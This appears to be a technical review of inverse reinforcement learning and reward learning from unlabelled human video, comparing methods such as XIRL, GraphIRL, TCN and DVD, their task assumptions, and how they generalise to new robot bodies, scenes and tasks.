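# Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Unlabelled Human Video: Task Assumptions and Generalisation to New Robots and Settings

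## What it takes to infer a reward from human video

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers, from an agent's behaviour, the reward the agent is pursuing. It appeals to roboticists because a good reward is hard to write down even for simple household jobs, while people do those jobs on camera every day. If a program could use footage of people closing drawers to score how well a robot's attempt is going, the robot could practise against that score and find its own way of moving. But the footage includes neither the person's motor commands nor any scores. Every method in this area therefore adds some assumption about the task, and the methods differ mainly in which assumption they add.

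### Rewards, values and dynamics

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $r(s, a, s')$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps available. Take a robot that has to close a drawer. The state is the position of the arm and the drawer, though in practice a camera image stands in for it. An action is a command to the motors. The transition distribution, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state once the robot has acted. The reward might be −1 for every time step on which the drawer is still open. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent wants the policy with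 the highest expected return:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right]$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward for the $k$-th step, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows $\pi$. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under that policy. Suppose the reward is −1 per step until the drawer closes, with no discounting, and each frame of a 12-frame-per-second video is one step. The value is −24 for a person who needs two more seconds to close the drawer, and −72 for a robot arm that needs six. Value differs even though the reward is the same, because value depends on the embodiment, meaning the acting body's shape, joints, gripper or hand, and possible actions. Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation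 by Observing Humans* that the ranking of states by value can still stay the same, even when one body is twice as fast as another.

*Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) includes the same idea in its problem statement, which gives the person and the robot separate MDPs that share states, reward and horizon but have different actions and dynamics. Sharing the states is a major simplification, because the states are images and a hand in a kitchen does not look like a gripper on a lab bench. The paper also drops the requirement that the reward depend only on the current state. For example, whether someone has moved two objects apart depends on how close the objects were at the start, so the reward function scores a short sequence of frames.

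IRL infers a reward from behaviour. Gleave and Toyer derive a procedure that computes the best behaviour under the current guess at the reward, compares it with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess, and repeats. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so the procedure needs a further principle to choose among them. It also needs a model of the demonstrator. Their primer covers maximum causal entropy IRL, which assumes that the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly. This assumption allows the program to treat a clumsy movement as a mistake rather than as evidence of an odd goal.

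This procedure fails at the first step when given a phone video of someone closing a drawer. To compute the best behaviour, the program needs the person's possible actions and the dynamics of their body in that kitchen, and it has neither. Researchers who work from video mostly skip this computation and train a network to score images or clips directly. They differ on whether to call the result IRL. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, use that name only for work with expert demonstrations on the robot itself and otherwise use the term visual reward learning. Alakuijala and colleagues call both IRL.

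### What the footage leaves out

Besides actions, raw video lacks reward labels, goal labels and any mark of where one attempt ends and the next begins, as the survey *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (2024) explains. It also lacks touch, force, depth and the person's sense of where their joints are. A drawer that sticks needs a harder push than one on good runners, but the two may look the same on film. In *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey of first-person footage, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that images alone cannot fully determine the forces and contact a robot needs. Unlabelled video also doesn't separate what the person caused from what would have happened anyway, such as a soft-close drawer pulling itself shut over the last few centimetres.

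A person's intention can also be ambiguous. Someone who pushes a drawer shut may want it shut, or may want to get past the cabinet. Verghese and Atkeson note that people multitask, interrupt one task to do another, and hesitate. They also note that large video datasets mostly contain successes. A network trained only on successes has seen no near misses, so it may give a high score to a gripper that makes the right sort of motion but misses the drawer.

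A robot could not directly follow even a complete record of a person's movements. A hand has more independently moving joints than most grippers, so different hand motions can map to the same robot command, and some have no feasible robot version. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) covers this problem under the heading of embodiment mismatch. A more hand-like robot does not necessarily help. In the experiments reported in *ImMimic* (2025), a method for imitating human video, simple grippers generally ended up closer to the human motion than multi-fingered robot hands did, after software had converted the motion for each robot. Robots also usually view their work through fixed cameras, sometimes with another on the wrist, while a person's head-mounted camera moves with the head. The person is filmed in a cluttered home, while the robot often works at a bench or in a simulator.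 Together, these differences in body, camera view and setting amount to a change of domain.

A reward is attractive under these conditions because it leaves the robot to work out the movements. One of the two main ways to use a reward is reinforcement learning, in which the robot acts, the learned reward scores the resulting images, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that scored well. Most versions rely on trial and error, but *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) also tests one that works from recordings. The policy learned from about 20 robot demonstrations per task, copying the high-reward steps more strongly than the rest. A real robot arm then closed a drawer in ten out of ten trials, compared with five out of ten when the policy copied every step equally. Ten trials is a small sample, but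 weighting the steps by reward also gave better results on the other three tasks.

The alternative is planning. Chen and colleagues train a second network to predict future camera frames from the current frame and a proposed series of actions. For each of many such series, the program predicts a video and scores it with the learned reward, then executes the series with the highest score. This requires a model of the robot's own dynamics, which human video cannot provide. According to Alakuijala and colleagues, training this model takes 10,000 trajectories of random exploration on the robot, or 600,000 steps.

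In both uses, a search for high scores also finds cases where the reward is wrong. When Ma and colleagues gave a planner more computation in a simulated kitchen, its success rate with their reward rose from about 30 to 44 per cent. With rewards built from other image networks, the extra computation often made results worse.

### Task information, from most to least

A method needs some way to connect the footage to the robot's task. The options below are ordered by how much information people must supply, from most to least.

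1. Paired frames. Someone marks by hand which human frame and which robot frame show the same stage of the task: fingers touching the drawer front here, gripper touching it there. This fixes the correspondence between the two bodies directly, at the price of fresh labour for each new pairing.
2. Same-task demonstrations. All the training videos show people (or robots) closing drawers, and nobody matches individual frames. The program can line the clips up along a common course from open to shut, as the method XIRL does. A new task needs a new set of videos.
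3. Task labels with some robot video. The clips cover many tasks and each one carries a category. A smaller set of robot clips carries some of the same categories, and the network has to learn what a human clip and a robot clip of one task have in common. Chen and colleagues work this way.
4. A goal image or a sentence at run time. The user names the task only when the robot starts work, with a photograph of the closed drawer or the words "close the drawer". The photograph normally has to come from the robot's own camera, so somebody must first bring the scene into its finished state. A sentence spares the user that trouble, but a network can only connect words to images if it has trained on material that people described in words, and so part of the labelling has moved elsewhere.
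5. Only the assumption that people act efficiently. Nobody annotates the training footage. If people take roughly the shortest route to what they want, then later frames lie closer to the end, and elapsed time can serve as the training signal. HOLD, the method of Alakuijala and colleagues, assumes demonstrations that follow "approximately shortest paths".

In practice researchers combine these. An estimate of time remaining is useful only once the goal is specified, so HOLD also takes a goal image at run time. Verghese and Atkeson train a separate reward for each task on human videos of that task, so their method relies on same-task demonstrations, although its language tags make it look like one that takes a sentence at run time. They also add ten robot demonstrations.

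The ranking measures how much people must supply, not how safe each assumption is. In one respect, the assumptions that require more from people are safer, because they are easier to check. Anyone can check a task label by watching the clip, but it is much harder to tell whether the person in the clip took a short route. Verghese and Atkeson's remarks about hesitation and interruption apply directly to methods that assume a short route.

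### The footage

Two datasets supply most of the human video in this literature, and they came about in opposite ways.

For *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) gave crowdworkers caption templates such as "Dropping something into something" and asked them to pick the objects, act out the template and upload a video. The clips in that first release ran from two to six seconds. Version 2 (SSv2) has 220,847 clips in 174 action classes, at about four seconds each. Qualcomm, which distributes the dataset, says on its *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset* page that five crowd actors checked each clip against its description, and that only clips confirmed by all five were included. Most of the footage is handheld and noticeably shaky.

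For *Ego4D*, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) recruited 931 participants in 74 locations across nine countries to wear head-mounted cameras for one to ten hours at a time, mostly without a script, and collected 3,670 hours of video. A typical raw recording lasts eight minutes. The sample leans towards cities and college towns. Much of the filming took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so there is a lot of cooking and cleaning, which is not much of a drawback for household robotics. Annotators wrote a timestamped sentence about each thing the wearer did, at a rate of 13.2 sentences per minute of video. Newer collections tend to add measurements. EgoDex, one of those that Wang and colleagues tabulate, has 829 hours of tabletop work with tracked hand positions.

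Researchers often call their training clips from these sources unlabelled, which is true in the narrow sense that the network never receives the task names, but somebody has already cut the clips. An SSv2 clip starts just before one purposeful action and stops soon after it, because a worker set out to film that action. The Ego4D clips that roboticists use seem to be similar. In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained an image network on Ego4D clips that each came with a sentence about the task in progress. Ma and colleagues chose the same training data but discarded the sentences, so their clips presumably have the same boundaries.

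The start and end points of a trimmed clip contain information about the task. In a clip cut around the closing of a drawer, the last frame shows a closed drawer, so time until the last frame is a reasonable proxy for progress. In an uncut eight-minute recording, the last frame may show the person answering the phone. Good results on trimmed clips are therefore weak evidence about raw footage, which the promise of learning from internet video depends on.

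Discarding the labels causes problems even when the video is still cut into clips. Qualcomm's class list for SSv2 has 1,482 clips of "Closing something" and 1,122 of "Pretending to close something without actually closing it". For opening, the pretended actions outnumber the real ones, 1,911 to 1,869. About 7,000 more clips belong to classes in which the action is a camera movement. A researcher with the labels can filter these clips out. Without them, a clip in which a hand approaches a drawer and the drawer stays open goes into training as another purposeful action, although only the hand tracks elapsed time.

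### Three kinds of generalisation

A learned reward can "generalise" in at least three ways. It may work in a new environment, where the robot and task stay the same but the room, objects or camera position changes. It may work for a new embodiment, meaning a body that never appeared in the training video. Or it may work for a new task. Success at one does not imply success at another, and a single experiment often changes several of these at once.

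Chen and colleagues test new environments and new tasks separately, which makes their results easier to interpret than most. However, their training data include robot video, so these tests do not show how the network performs with a robot absent from that data. HOLD and the reward of Ma and colleagues are trained only on video of people, so every robot is a new embodiment for them. The environment is also always new, because the training videos come from homes and workplaces while the tests take place in simulators and laboratories. When such a reward fails, the result alone does not show whether the new embodiment or the new environment caused the failure.

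New tasks are the hardest of the three to identify. Ma and colleagues describe their robot tasks as unseen. No robot doing them appeared in training, but the thousands of hours of domestic video very probably include people closing drawers. Alakuijala and colleagues counted the relevant clips in SSv2. They found 62 labelled clips of someone closing a drawer and none of someone turning a tap, but 3,199 of someone pushing an object from left to right, which is fairly similar to turning a tap. They concede that it is difficult to find a manipulation task unrelated to all 174 classes when templates are as broad as "Moving something up", and they claim generalisation to at least one new task.

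Labels make a test on new tasks look cleaner, because a new task is then a category that the researchers held out. But Chen and colleagues had pretrained their reward's video encoder on all of SSv2, so clips from the held-out categories had already shaped the features the reward relies on.

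## Learning from many demonstrations of one task

Clips of people closing drawers differ in the kitchen, the hands, the camera angle and the time taken, but in each of them a hand reaches the drawer and the gap then shrinks until the drawer is shut. The case for grouping videos by task rests on this regularity. A learner cannot tell from a single clip which changes matter, because the person may also lean forward, a shadow may cross the floor and a kettle may start to steam as the drawer closes. Other clips of drawers closing show that the kettle is irrelevant. Clips of people pouring tea would not help with this, because they don't show a drawer closing.

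Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, give the example of pouring, where every video includes the first touch of the container and the moment it leaves the table, whatever the container and however fast the person moves. A network that has to match frames across such videos can only use features that appear in most of them and in the same order. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) argue in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* that, in a large enough set of videos of one task, these features are the stages of the task. If the videos also show different bodies, training discourages the network from relying on features specific to one body.

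Dwibedi and colleagues call their method self-supervised because nobody labels individual frames. Hadji, Derpanis and Jepson (2021) class it as weakly supervised in *Representation Learning via Global Temporal Alignment and Cycle-Consistency*. That seems the better description, because someone has to know that all the clips show the same action.

### Matching by hand, by clock and not at all

Before roboticists took up this idea, they had other ways to connect a human frame with a robot frame. It helps to start with the one that requires the most human effort, though roboticists did not invent them in that order.

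In *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (RLV), Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) annotate a small number of frames in human videos and in recordings of a robot moving at random. Software uses the annotations to pair the frames, and training penalises the squared distance between the features of each pair. Another network learns from the robot's data which action leads from one set of features to the next, and fills in the actions missing from the human videos. The rewards for the human clips are crude, with 10 for the last step and 0 for every other step. The robot learns from these clips and from its own attempts, which the simulator scores with a sparse reward, given only when the task is complete.

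A simulated robot given videos of real people learned to push an object and open a drawer in about half the steps that ordinary reinforcement learning needed. The robot probably did not learn what the task was from the videos. In a related test, where the observed clips came from a simulated robot, Schmeckpeper and colleagues set every reward on those clips to zero. This hurt learning, but the robot still reached the best solution because the simulator's own reward defined the task, while the clips mainly sped up exploration.

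A clock can replace the annotator. For *Time-Contrastive Networks* (TCN), Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) filmed each action with two smartphones and synchronised the recordings. Their network turns each frame into an embedding, a short list of numbers. Take a frame $a$, the frame $p$ that the other camera recorded at the same instant, and a frame $n$ from another moment in the same sequence. Training aims for

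$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + m < \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network and $m$ a fixed margin. The frames $a$ and $p$ look different but show the same state of the world. The frames $a$ and $n$ may look nearly identical, except that the cup is a little fuller in one of them. To satisfy the condition, the network has to encode how full the cup is and disregard the viewpoint.

Sermanet and colleagues then gave a real robot arm a single video of a person pouring. At each time step, the reward increased as the robot's image got closer to the human frame with the same time index. After ten rounds of ten attempts, the arm poured beads into a cup consistently. It failed when the reward came from a network trained on the same footage without matching frames from the two cameras, which suggests that synchronised views mattered a great deal. Very little internet video has synchronised views. The robot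 also has to keep pace with the person, because the reward compares frames by time index. The training data included about 20 minutes of robot arms handling cups, so the robot's body was not new to the network. Sermanet and colleagues found this footage important for relating human pouring to robot pouring.

*Third-Person Imitation Learning*, by Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), does not need matched frames. One classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a non-expert's, and a domain classifier learns to tell whether an image comes from the demonstrator's surroundings or the learner's. Both use the same features, which training adjusts so that the domain classifier fails, a technique called domain confusion. The reward is the estimated probability that an expert produced the frames. The experiments used simulations of a point moving to a target, a two-jointed arm and a balancing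 pendulum, and involved no people. Colour, arm length or camera angle differed between the two domains. The learner found reasonable policies for all three tasks.

Domain confusion can remove too much information. When Stadie and colleagues changed the camera angle for the pendulum, the remaining features held too little information and the method failed. Domain confusion also only makes the two sets of features hard to tell apart overall, so it can still match a hand touching a drawer with a gripper backing away instead of a gripper touching a drawer. RLV uses domain confusion too, and Schmeckpeper and colleagues added their paired frames because even a few improved the features substantially.

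### How XIRL turns matching into a reward

*XIRL* (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning; Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gets the correspondence only from the fact that all the videos show the same task. It trains a network using temporal cycle consistency, a method from Dwibedi and colleagues. For each frame in one video, the method finds the frame with the closest embedding in another video, then finds the closest match to that second frame in the original video. If that match is the starting frame, the starting frame is cycle-consistent. The network is trained to make as many frames as possible cycle-consistent across all pairs of videos.

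"Closest" is an all-or-nothing choice, so a small improvement in the network often changes nothing, and gradient-based training has nothing to follow. The method therefore uses a weighted average of all the frames, in which closer frames count for much more. Let $u_1, \dots, u_N$ be the embeddings of one video and $v_1, \dots, v_M$ those of the other. For a starting frame $u_t$, the soft nearest neighbour is

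$$\tilde v = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\|u_t - v_k\|^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\|u_t - v_j\|^2}}$$

The way back gives each frame of the original video a probability $\beta_k$, and these probabilities give an average position $\mu$:

$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-\|\tilde v - u_k\|^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\|\tilde v - u_j\|^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \beta_k\, k$$

The loss for this frame is $(\mu - t)^2$, the squared number of frames by which the cycle missed its starting point.

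Suppose that each embedding is a single number. A person closes a drawer in three frames with embeddings 0, 2 and 4, for open, half closed and closed. A gripper closes it in four frames, with embeddings 0, 1, 2 and 4. The cycle starts at the person's middle frame, whose embedding is 2. Its squared distances to the gripper's frames are 4, 1, 0 and 4, which give weights of about 0.01, 0.26, 0.71 and 0.01, so the soft nearest neighbour is about 1.74. Matching this value back to the person's three frames gives probabilities of about 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01, and an average position of 1.96. The cycle started at frame 2, so the loss is only 0.002, even though the videos differ in length.

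Now suppose that the network has learned to recognise grippers, and gives all four gripper frames the embedding 5. Whichever human frame the cycle starts from, the soft nearest neighbour is 5, and the cycle returns to the person's last frame, at 4. The loss is about 1 for the middle frame and 4 for the opening frame. The network can reduce it only by spreading the gripper's frames along the course of the task. Giving every frame in both videos the same embedding does not work either, because every cycle then ends at the middle of the video.

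Dwibedi and colleagues also tried a loss that accounts for the spread of the probabilities $\beta_k$. On unseen pouring clips, it scored 0.85 for alignment, compared with 0.61 for the plain squared error, where 1 means the order is perfectly preserved. Zakka and colleagues describe XIRL as using the plain squared error.

After training, the network is frozen. The goal embedding $g$ is the mean embedding of the last frames of all the videos, and the reward for a state $s$ is

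$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s) - g\|^2$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the embedding of the current image and $\kappa$ is the average distance from the videos' first frames to the goal. In the example, both videos end at 4, so $g = 4$, and both start at distance 4, so $\kappa = 4$. The gripper's four frames then earn −4, −2.25, −1 and 0. Unlike in TCN, the reward has no time index. A slow robot is never out of step with a demonstration, although it does add up more negative reward on its way.

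### Bodies that the videos do not show

To test this on new bodies, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation seen from above in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a marked zone. The agent is a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can sweep all the blocks at once, while the gripper and the short stick often have to move them one at a time. The gripper's demonstrations are on average more than twice as long as the long stick's. The researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations for each body by running policies trained on the true reward and discarding the unsuccessful runs.

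In each of four experiments, Zakka and colleagues trained the reward on three bodies, then used it to train the fourth. The held-out body learned the task considerably better with XIRL's reward than with rewards from a one-camera TCN, a classifier of final frames, or an older method that pairs frames by elapsed time. It also learned at least as fast as with the simulator's reward, which increases only when a block enters the zone.

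This experiment keeps the scene and camera the same, so it comes closer than most in the field to testing a new body with nothing else changed. The four cases are not equally hard. The medium stick is closer to interpolation because it lies between two sticks that the network had seen. The gripper is the better test because the network had seen only sticks.

The variety of demonstrators probably matters. Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, note that XIRL relies on several distinct experts, and they designed a method for learning from one. They report that it clearly outperformed its baselines, which included a version of XIRL with a single demonstrating body. They also describe imitation across bodies as under-defined, since it is unclear whether a humanoid imitating a cheetah should crawl or walk in the same direction. Videos of a single demonstrator don't resolve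 this, but videos of several different bodies show the same outcome reached with different gaits. A theoretical result also shows that experts with different dynamics can narrow down the reward further than one expert can.

To test transfer from people to robots, Zakka and colleagues used the pushing videos from RLV. They trained XIRL on the human videos alone, without the paired frames, and then used its reward to teach a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck. The arm learned in fewer steps than with RLV or with the sparse reward alone. The comparison with RLV is only approximate, because they took RLV's results from the earlier paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm. It is also unclear whether the arm learned from XIRL's reward alone. Zakka and colleagues describe a policy that learns only from the inferred reward and mention adding a sparse reward as an option,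 whereas Kumar and colleagues list XIRL among the methods that used the environment's reward to improve performance. If the arm did receive both rewards, the experiment shows that human video can speed up learning, but not that it can specify the task.

XIRL was not tested on a real robot, which Zakka and colleagues attributed to the COVID-19 pandemic. They did film a real task, moving five pens into a mug and then into a glass, using nine kinds of "hand" that included tweezers, ski gloves and the claws of a lobster costume. On held-out videos, the reward was high when the pens ended up in the glass, and roughly half as high when a bare hand left them in the mug. But the network had trained on all nine kinds of hand, and no policy was trained with this reward, so this result is only an illustration.

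### Comparing objects instead of pixels

XIRL's network takes whole images as input, so it can still fail when the robot's surroundings look unlike those in the videos. Kumar and colleagues found that it performed much worse there. Their remedy, GraphIRL, discards the pixels before the matching starts. An existing detector, trained on a large collection of YouTube video, draws a box around the hand and each object. The program keeps only the corners of each box and the distances between the boxes' centres. These form a graph in which every object is a node linked to every other.

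One small network processes each object alone and another processes each pair of objects. The program adds up the results for each object, passes them through a further network, and averages over the objects to get an embedding for the frame. GraphIRL then uses the same cycles as XIRL and a reward of the same form. A hand pushing a mug and a gripper pushing a cube look similar to GraphIRL, since each is a pair of boxes moving together towards a goal. In a pushing experiment, replacing the pairwise network with one that reads all the boxes as a single list lowered the success rate from 80 to 61 per cent.

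Kumar and colleagues made a version of X-MAGICAL with randomised colours and shapes, so that both the body and the appearance of the scene were new. When rewards were learned in the plain version and used in the varied one, GraphIRL's gave success rates of 58 per cent for the gripper and 99 per cent for the long stick, compared with 35 and 56 per cent for XIRL's. When rewards were learned in the varied version and used in the plain one, GraphIRL's did better for three of the four bodies.

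They also collected videos of people reaching for a marker and putting a peg in a box, and took the pushing videos from RLV. Here they used no environment reward at all, so the videos did have to specify the task. In simulation, an xArm robot arm trained on GraphIRL's reward succeeded in 83 per cent of pushing attempts, compared with 19 per cent for XIRL and 51 per cent for a hand-written reward. They then ran the trained policies on a real xArm, 15 times per task. The number of successes was:

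| Task | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| Push | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Peg in box | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The advantage over XIRL is too large and consistent to be luck. The advantage over the hand-written reward, which Kumar and colleagues emphasise, is two trials out of 15 on one task, and the hand-written reward was ahead by one trial on the other two. Human video therefore seems to have done about as well as an engineer. All the learning took place in simulation and only the finished policies were tested on the real arm, so the experiment does not show whether the reward could guide trial-and-error learning on a real robot.

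Boxes also omit information about an object's state. A cup's box stays the same while the cup fills, so GraphIRL would not work on the pouring task that TCN handled. It suits tasks in which success depends on where objects are.

### When the clips do not match

Cycle consistency assumes that the two clips really correspond. If one shows a drawer closing and the other shows someone pouring tea, the network can still make the loss small. For example, if it gives the start, middle and end of both clips the embeddings 0, 2 and 4, almost every frame will cycle back to itself, even though a half-closed drawer does not correspond to a half-full cup. The network has probably learned something that changes in the same order in both clips, such as how far the hand has come into view. A low loss is therefore not proof that the clips correspond. People have to ensure this in advance, so Dwibedi and colleagues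 train only on pairs from the same action category.

The goal embedding has the same problem. If a closed drawer and a full cup have different embeddings, their average doesn't correspond to any real state, and a robot that moves towards it won't complete any particular task. If they have the same embedding, that embedding can only represent something like the end of the clip.

Even within one task, the correspondence between demonstrations may be incomplete. In an example from Zakka and colleagues, a hand may scoop up five pens at once and put them in a cup, while a gripper moves them one by one. No frame of the hand's video then matches the moment when the gripper has delivered two pens. They argue that demonstrations of the same task always share some states, and the results with the long stick suggest that this can be enough. Repetitive tasks are harder because the third wipe of a table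 looks like the first, so a cycle that starts in one can easily end in the other. Dwibedi and colleagues left rope-jumping and guitar-strumming out of their tests because they could not define unambiguous key events for them.

Failed attempts are the most harmful. XIRL assumes that every video ends in success, both when it matches the videos and when it averages their last frames. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested XIRL when this assumption is false. They added random actions to good X-MAGICAL policies to produce an even mixture of runs that delivered different numbers of blocks. Then they trained XIRL on 200 runs from each of three bodies and used the reward to train the medium stick.

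With the mixed demonstrations, the medium stick did not get any blocks near the zone, although it had pushed in all three with the same number of successful demonstrations. Mattson and colleagues had given XIRL true goal images in the mixed case, so a bad average of last frames cannot explain the result. The likely cause is the matching, which treats the end of a failed run as equivalent to the end of a successful one. Consistent with this, the learned reward rose sharply towards the end of a failed run.

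Adding judgements of run quality recovered most of the lost performance. In one variant, a rater sorts the 600 training runs by quality, and the matching takes place only between runs of similar quality. Runs that got equally far do have stages in common, so the original assumption holds within each group. Another variant drops the matching and learns a reward from 5,000 judgements of which of two runs is better. Both did far better than XIRL on the same mixed data, but neither equalled XIRL trained on successes. The policies trained on pairwise judgements tended to push in as many blocks as they could in one sweep and neglect the rest. Mattson and colleagues generated all the judgements from the true reward, so human raters, who make mistakes, would probably do less well.

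The same experiments cast doubt on the convenient method of evaluating rewards by checking whether they rank recorded runs correctly. The reward from XIRL on mixed data put 75 per cent of pairs in the right order but trained a useless policy. The reward from the quality-sorted variant trained a competent policy despite ordering only 71 per cent of pairs correctly. A robot in training visits states that the recordings do not cover, and a single badly scored region can be enough to mislead it.

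Sorting internet video by task would therefore not be enough, because someone would also have to remove the failed and pretended attempts.

### The price of each new task

The videos must be sorted this way, but they need not show the robot's body. A team that replaces its gripper can keep the reward and retrain only the policy. After the same change, RLV needs new paired frames, and TCN probably needs new footage of the robot.

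This approach needs a separate reward for each task. XIRL's network trains in under half an hour on a desktop machine with one graphics card, but collecting the videos takes more work. Kumar and colleagues used between 162 and 256 for each task, and acknowledge that collecting them still takes human labour. With only 49 pushing videos, the success rate in simulation was 67 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the full set. Filming full sets for a factory robot with ten jobs would take a few days. A household robot with a thousand jobs would need about 160,000 videos even at 162 per job, which is approaching the size of SSv2, and the reward learned for closing drawers would not help in learning the reward for closing cupboards.

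## Learning from task labels and a little robot video

A network can learn from SSv2's category labels to judge whether two clips show the same task. It could then serve a household robot in all thousand of its jobs. For each new task, the user would give the network one video, and it would score the robot's attempts against that video. Because a gripper does not look like a hand, researchers usually add a few robot clips with some of the same labels to the training data.

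### An action classifier as the reward

Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues (2020), in *Concept2Robot*, used the labels without any robot clips. They took a network that sorts videos into SSv2's 174 categories and trained a simulated robot arm so that the network would put videos of the arm in the right category.

*Concept2Robot 2.0*, a project by Singh and Liao that builds on the released code, describes how the policy is trained. The policy receives an instruction and an image of the starting scene, and outputs a whole movement at once: a target position for the gripper and the forces that shape its path over 49 time steps. The simulator executes the movement without corrections and renders it as a video. The reward is the classifier's confidence that the video belongs to the instructed category. Each task gets its own policy, which usually trains for weeks over 100,000 attempts. A final policy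 then learns to imitate all the others.

The final policy learned a large share of its 78 tasks. Singh and Liao list some of the original success rates for single-task policies: 95 per cent for pushing something from left to right, 88 per cent for moving one object closer to another, and 51 per cent for putting one object behind another. Because the classifier can assign high confidence to a failed attempt, Shao and colleagues measured success with a separate test that they wrote by hand for each task.

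A classifier of this kind can only reward the 174 tasks it has outputs for. To add a task, someone has to collect clips of it and retrain the network. The categories are also coarse. "Closing something" covers drawers, doors and jars, so in a kitchen with an open drawer and an open cupboard, closing either one could earn the reward.

### Asking whether two clips show the same task

A year later, Chen and colleagues replaced the list of task categories with a comparison between videos. Their Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD) takes two videos and estimates the probability that both show the same task. At run time, it compares a person's demonstration with the robot's attempt, so the user can specify a task that has no category, as long as someone can film it.

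Training uses three clips at a time: an anchor $d_i$, a clip $d_i'$ with the same task label, and a clip $d_j$ with a different label. If $R_\theta$ is the network's estimate, training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log R_\theta(d_i, d_i') + \log\left(1 - R_\theta(d_i, d_j)\right)\right]$$

A network that gives 0.9 to the matching pair and 0.2 to the other has a loss of about 0.33, while one that gives 0.5 to every pair has a loss of 1.39.

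Human clips greatly outnumber robot clips, so the program draws the anchor from the robot clips half the time. It does the same for $d_j$, and for $d_i'$ whenever robot clips of that task exist. Whether both clips show a gripper is therefore a poor cue to whether they match, because such pairs are about as common among mismatches as among matches. The balance is imperfect because $d_i'$ is always a human clip when the anchor's category has no robot clips. This could teach the network to give lower scores to any pair of a human clip and a robot clip. That should do little harm in planning, which depends only on which of the robot's options scores highest.

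DVD uses an encoder to turn each of two videos into a list of numbers, and a small network to compare the lists. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on all of SSv2 and then froze it, so only the comparison network learns from the triplets.

The robot chooses actions by planning with its video prediction model. In simulation, it samples 100 random action sequences and executes one of the five whose predicted videos score best against the human demonstration. It repeats the process twice more, each time from the resulting state.

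### What DVD assumes

The formal assumptions are fairly modest. The person and the robot share a reward function for each task, and both sets of videos are sorted by task. The human videos cover $N$ tasks and the robot videos cover $M$ of them, with Chen and colleagues expecting $M$ to be much smaller than $N$. The robot may later face tasks outside those $N$. Nobody has to match frames, record actions or make the human and robot scenes look alike.

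The robot must already be able to do the tasks shown in the robot clips. In simulation, Chen and colleagues produced the clips with a planner that used a hand-written reward for each task and a perfect model of the simulator. On the real arm, they used a script with some random noise. DVD therefore saves engineering on later tasks, but not on the ones in the robot clips.

The labels also limit how narrowly "same task" can be defined. Two clips labelled "Closing something" count as a match even if one shows a drawer and the other a jar, so DVD isn't trained to tell them apart. After a demonstration of closing a drawer, the robot might close the cupboard instead.

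### New scenes, new tasks and a real arm

Chen and colleagues tested DVD on a simulated Sawyer arm at a table with a drawer, a tap and a coffee cup. The target tasks were to close the drawer, turn the tap to the right and push the cup towards a coffee machine. To test new environments, they trained the reward on 120 robot clips of each target task, with or without human clips. The first test scene changed the colours, the second also changed the camera angle, and the third also changed the arrangement of the objects. Human clips raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average, and they still helped when the researchers added categories unrelated to the target tasks.

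These environments were new to the reward but not to the whole system, because Chen and colleagues trained a separate video prediction model for each one on random movement recorded there. Rearrangement was not entirely new even to the reward, since half of the robot clips used to train it came from a rearranged version of the training scene.

For new tasks, they kept the original scene and removed all clips of the three targets from the comparison network's training. The robot clips now showed opening the drawer, moving something from right to left, and leaving everything where it was. The success rates, in per cent over 300 trials per task, were:

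| Reward | Drawer | Tap | Cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 20 | 9 | 32 | 20 |
| Robot clips only, human demonstration | 67 | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| Robot clips only, robot demonstration | 29 | 24 | 28 | 27 |
| Robot clips + 3 human categories | 66 | 19 | 40 | 42 |
| Robot clips + 6 human categories | 59 | 17 | 56 | 44 |
| Robot clips + 9 human categories | 58 | 53 | 55 | 55 |
| Robot clips + 12 human categories | 32 | 49 | 57 | 46 |

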